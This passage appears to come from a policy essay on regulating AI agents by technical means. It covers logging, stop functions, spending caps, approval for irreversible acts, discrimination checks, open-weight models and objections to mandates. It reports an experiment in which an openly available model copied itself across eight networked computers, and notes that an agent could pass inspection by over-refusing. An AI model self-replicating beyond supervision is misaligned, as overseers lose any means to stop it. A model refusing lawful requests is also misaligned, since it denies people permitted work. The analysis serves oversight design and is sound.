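| Keep logs | Clear | Yes | Indirect, but lost evidence is rarely recoverable | Rare | Compare logs with other firms' records | Require logging by software outside the model |
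| Provide a working stop function | Clear, if the law sets a time limit | Yes | Can be grave | Rare, but a sudden halt may itself do harm | Timed drills | Require it, with a safe state to stop in |
| Limit spending | Clear | Usually, except for metered services | Varies, sometimes recoverable | Common, but users can raise the cap | Test payments | Require a cap and let users set the amount |
| Restrict access to personal data | Clear for categories of data, vague for "necessary" data | Yes | Nobody can undo a disclosure | Fairly common | Inspect permissions | Require access limits, and review what is necessary |
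| Get approval for irreversible acts | Clear only for listed acts | Often | Grave for some acts, trivial for others | Emergencies | Easy for the block, hard for the reviewer's attention | Require it for a short list of acts |
| Disclose that one is an AI | Clear | Yes | Usually modest | Rare | Start a conversation | Require an automatic notice |
| Avoid discrimination | Mostly unclear for a single decision | Rarely | Grave and often hard to repair | Some differences are lawful | Compare outcomes across groups | Require records and a review of outcomes |
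| Take reasonable care | Unclear | Rarely | Varies | Constant | Case by case | Rely on liability, with missing safeguards as evidence |

The case for mandatory logging is that the other duties are much harder to enforce without a log, whether or not logging prevents any particular act. A regulator can also check a log without trusting the company, for example by comparing an agent's record of its payments with the bank's.

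A stop function needs a measurable target, such as OpenAI's 35 seconds, which an inspector can check with a timed drill. The right target depends on what the system is used for, since an agent that trades shares can lose a lot of money in 35 seconds.

Some spending limits don't need to block a purchase. The SARC design also includes "soft" constraints, which trigger a response when an agent exceeds a budget over a period. In Besanson's simulation, slowing the agent down at that point reduced overspending by 89.5% compared with a standard policy engine. He attributes the reduction to having a planned response in the right place, which other systems could copy. A law could therefore require a response to overspending without requiring a refusal.

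Software can guarantee only some kinds of disclosure. It can display "You are talking to an AI" at the start of every conversation, whatever the model writes. But a user may later ask, in many different ways, whether the message really comes from a nurse. An honest answer then depends on the model's training, with a separate model checking the answer where the stakes are high.

### Approval for an email that makes a promise

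A law requiring a person to approve every irreversible act by an AI system would be far too broad, because even sending an email is irreversible once the recipient has read it. People would face so many requests that they would stop reading them. The list of acts that need approval has to be short enough for each request to get some attention. It might include permanently deleting someone else's records, transferring money that the bank cannot recall, and publishing claims about a named person.

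A promise like Heyneman's sponsorship is harder to check because it is made by email. The agent sends "We are happy to sponsor the event for 24,000 francs" with the same tool call as "What time is lunch?", so a check that looks only at the operation cannot distinguish them. A guard model could read the text and flag such promises, but it would miss some. The duty to get approval therefore passes the visibility test when the act is a payment or a deletion, but largely fails it when the act is a promise in ordinary language.

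Contract law could cover the gap. A legislature could make an agent's promise above a certain amount binding on its user only if the user has confirmed it through a separate channel. This adapts the cancellable contracts that O'Keefe and colleagues propose for agents that mislead people. The other party would have a good reason to ask for confirmation before relying on the promise, and a system like AULA could provide that confirmation.

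Some honest people would lose out under this rule. An organiser might turn away another sponsor because of the agent's email and then learn that the agreement is worthless. The threshold therefore has to be high enough to exempt everyday purchases, and the organiser must have an easy way to check. Under those conditions, the rule seems better than holding users to expensive promises they never approved. It also works if the agent's developer has built no safeguards, because it doesn't depend on detecting the promise before the email is sent.

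### Discrimination that appears only in the totals

Suppose a company uses an agent to shortlist job applicants. Software can easily hide each applicant's name and sex from the model, and an inspector can confirm that it does. But a career break or membership of a women's football team may still reveal the applicant's sex. The agent could therefore reject more women for no good reason even if the safeguard works as designed.

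A single rejection usually does not prove discrimination. Suppose 100 men and 100 women with similar qualifications apply, and the agent shortlists 30 of the men and 15 of the women. The difference needs an explanation, even though nobody can identify which women the agent should have chosen. A check applied to each decision separately could not have detected that difference.

If the company sends no rejections until the round closes, it can compare the results for men and women while they are still easy to change. Software can enforce this wait by holding the rejection letters until someone has made the comparison and, if the gap exceeds a set size, until a named person has reviewed the shortlist.

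A gap should trigger a review but not decide its outcome, and a law should not prohibit every gap. Fewer of the women may hold a licence the job requires, and with ten applicants a large gap can easily arise by chance. The company needs to know applicants' sex to make the comparison, so it has to store that information where the shortlisting agent cannot access it.

This arrangement technically enforces a procedure and leaves people to judge whether there is discrimination. It suits recruitment because applicants already expect to wait, but it would not suit emergency housing, where holding every refusal until the end of the month would leave people on the street.

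### Matching duties to control

Prifti and colleagues, who reviewed 174 papers on regulation by design, note that Article 25 of the GDPR places its duty on organisations rather than on the designers of their technology. This is reasonable where an organisation can choose or configure its tools, but a small clinic that buys a scheduling agent cannot add a permission setting the supplier left out. Regulation should therefore require the supplier to provide the setting and the clinic to use it, as with view-only access to email.

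Agents complicate this because they can choose new tools while they are running. Nannini and colleagues point out that, under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems are expected to monitor how these interact with other AI systems. But the Act has no mechanism to make a tool's supplier cooperate when the agent has just selected the tool and the supplier has no contract with the provider. Its preamble only encourages such suppliers to help. A deployer could limit its agent to tools whose suppliers have agreed to share records, though this would make the agent less flexible. For the riskiest services, such as payments, it makes more sense for the law to bind the service directly.

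The timing of enforcement should also depend on who owes the duty. O'Keefe and colleagues think checks before release suit developers better than private users, because developers are far fewer and can more easily bear the cost. By the same reasoning, a regulator could inspect the handful of platforms through which most companies run their agents, and investigate individual deployers after complaints. An ordinary user should owe few technical duties. Liability for knowingly using a lawless agent would cover someone who deliberately removes a safeguard and then causes harm.

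### Models that anyone can download

This division of duties is hardest to apply to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Users can run such a model without the developer's guard model, permission checks or stop function, and can retrain it to refuse less. A law that requires the developer to keep safeguards around the model therefore works for the developer's own service but has almost no effect on downloaded copies.

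A regulator could still require the developer of an open-weight model to test it before publishing the weights, because they cannot be withheld afterwards. Once the weights are published, anyone who offers a service built on the model should have the same duties as other deployers. A company that runs a recruitment agent on such a model controls the agent's permissions and logs, so it cannot reasonably blame the developer if they are missing.

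Neither duty will stop someone who ignores the law, or a copy that nobody is supervising. Blycha and colleagues cite an experiment in which Anthropic researchers tested whether an openly available model could copy itself across a network of eight computers. It reached all eight in four of five trials, although the researchers had made the break-in step trivial. A copy that spreads like this has no central off switch and nobody clearly responsible for it.

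AULA would not prevent the copying, but such an agent would need money, data or computing power, often from someone else. Blycha and colleagues want banks and other services to refuse any agent that cannot prove its registration. Each organisation could adopt this rule without waiting for the others, and an unregistered agent could obtain less as more of them did so.

Some banks already apply a cruder version of a registration rule. According to Blycha and colleagues, banks at the forefront of using agents have begun to block other companies' agents from customer accounts because they cannot tell what the customer authorised. Reliable proof of authority would give these banks a reason to admit some of those agents, so a registration rule might widen access as well as restrict it.

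A bank that checks agents' registration may never ask for it from an agent using a customer's logged-in browser, because the agent can pass for the customer. Only honest agents would then face the check. It is more dependable to place limits on every request, such as a cap on daily transfers, a delay before the first payment to a new recipient, or a code sent to the customer's phone. These work whether the request comes from a person, a commercial agent or a downloaded model. They don't prevent harm that can be done without a bank or other regulated service, such as a false accusation on an open forum.

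O'Keefe and colleagues mention that makers of specialised AI chips could design them to run an agent only if an approved body had certified it as law-following. This could cover downloaded models running in large data centres. But the Anthropic team expected that by the end of 2026, models small enough to run on commercial internet-connected devices would be able to copy themselves, and a rule for data-centre chips would not cover those models.

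A ban on possessing unapproved agents would reach further still, covering even students experimenting on a laptop. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that strict limits on possession could create risks if agents become very powerful. Such a ban would be hard to enforce, so protecting the services where an agent's request would take effect is more promising.

### Frozen technology, large firms and box-ticking

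The most common objection to technical mandates is that they lock in current technology. A law that prescribes today's sandbox may oblige companies to keep using it after attackers have learned to escape it. Prifti and colleagues also note the concern that onerous duties discourage developers from innovating. The objection is a good reason for most mandates to require a capability with a measurable target, such as stopping within a set time, and to let companies choose the method.

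Regulators can still mandate specific mechanisms, and have done so once these were shown to work. Australia has required automatic emergency braking in all new light vehicles since March 2025. After a mid-air collision over Überlingen in 2002, international aviation rules required pilots to follow a cockpit collision warning even if air traffic control instructed otherwise. In both cases, regulators required a narrow response to a well-understood danger. Few safeguards for AI agents are as mature, though spending caps and restricted permissions come close.

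Limits outside the model may also go out of date more slowly than the models do. Blycha and colleagues describe a study in which Ben Kereopa-Yorke and co-workers put the same layer of fixed software around ten models from five suppliers. With this layer, the gap between the highest and lowest refusal rates fell from 95.9 to 21.9 percentage points, and every model became more accurate about when to refuse. Changing a configuration file adapted a later version from one Australian state's rules to another's. These systems only answered questions from the public, so the results may not apply to agents that take actions.

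A related danger of central enforcement is that one mistake affects everyone at once. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a single district judge changing how every law-following agent interprets a statute. They suggest sending such disputes to panels of judges drawn at random from across the country. A regulator could similarly apply a new technical limit to a few companies first and check for wrongly blocked requests before extending it.

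Another objection is that mandates favour large firms, which can spread a fixed cost over more customers. If a safeguard costs £50,000 a year, a company with a million users pays five pence per user, while one with a thousand pays £50. AULA could make this worse, since it needs a registry, a record system and legally drafted code for every agent. Exempting small firms would be a poor solution, because their agents can empty a bank account just as large firms' agents can.

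It would be better to base the duties on what the agent can do. A firm whose agent only summarises public documents would then have almost nothing to build. For riskier agents, the software platform could provide logging, caps and a stop function, which small deployers would only have to switch on. This would reduce small firms' disadvantage but not remove it, and would make them more dependent on large platforms. A public registry and free reference software would help limit that dependence.

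The third objection, that companies will tick boxes, is the best supported by evidence. They can install a confirmation step that nobody reads or a log that nobody checks. AULA would not prevent this either. If a manager approves a request without thinking, the system only records who approved it. Even a company that tests its safeguards can be misled, because the tests may be wrong. Wiles found that in one exercise the rules in the code were correct but the tests contained errors.

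Regulators can examine performance instead of documents. Blycha and colleagues mention a penalty against FIIG Securities, an Australian firm that had a plan for responding to security incidents but had never tested it. An inspector could test an agent by submitting forbidden requests without warning and counting how many take effect. The inspector should also submit unusual but lawful requests and count how many the software blocks, because otherwise a company could pass by refusing nearly everything.

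Such inspections need skilled staff and access to a realistic copy of the system, which many regulators lack. A legislature that cannot provide them should mandate fewer safeguards and choose those that are easiest to test. An inspector can try a payment above the cap in a few minutes, but would need months of records to find out whether managers carefully review what they approve.
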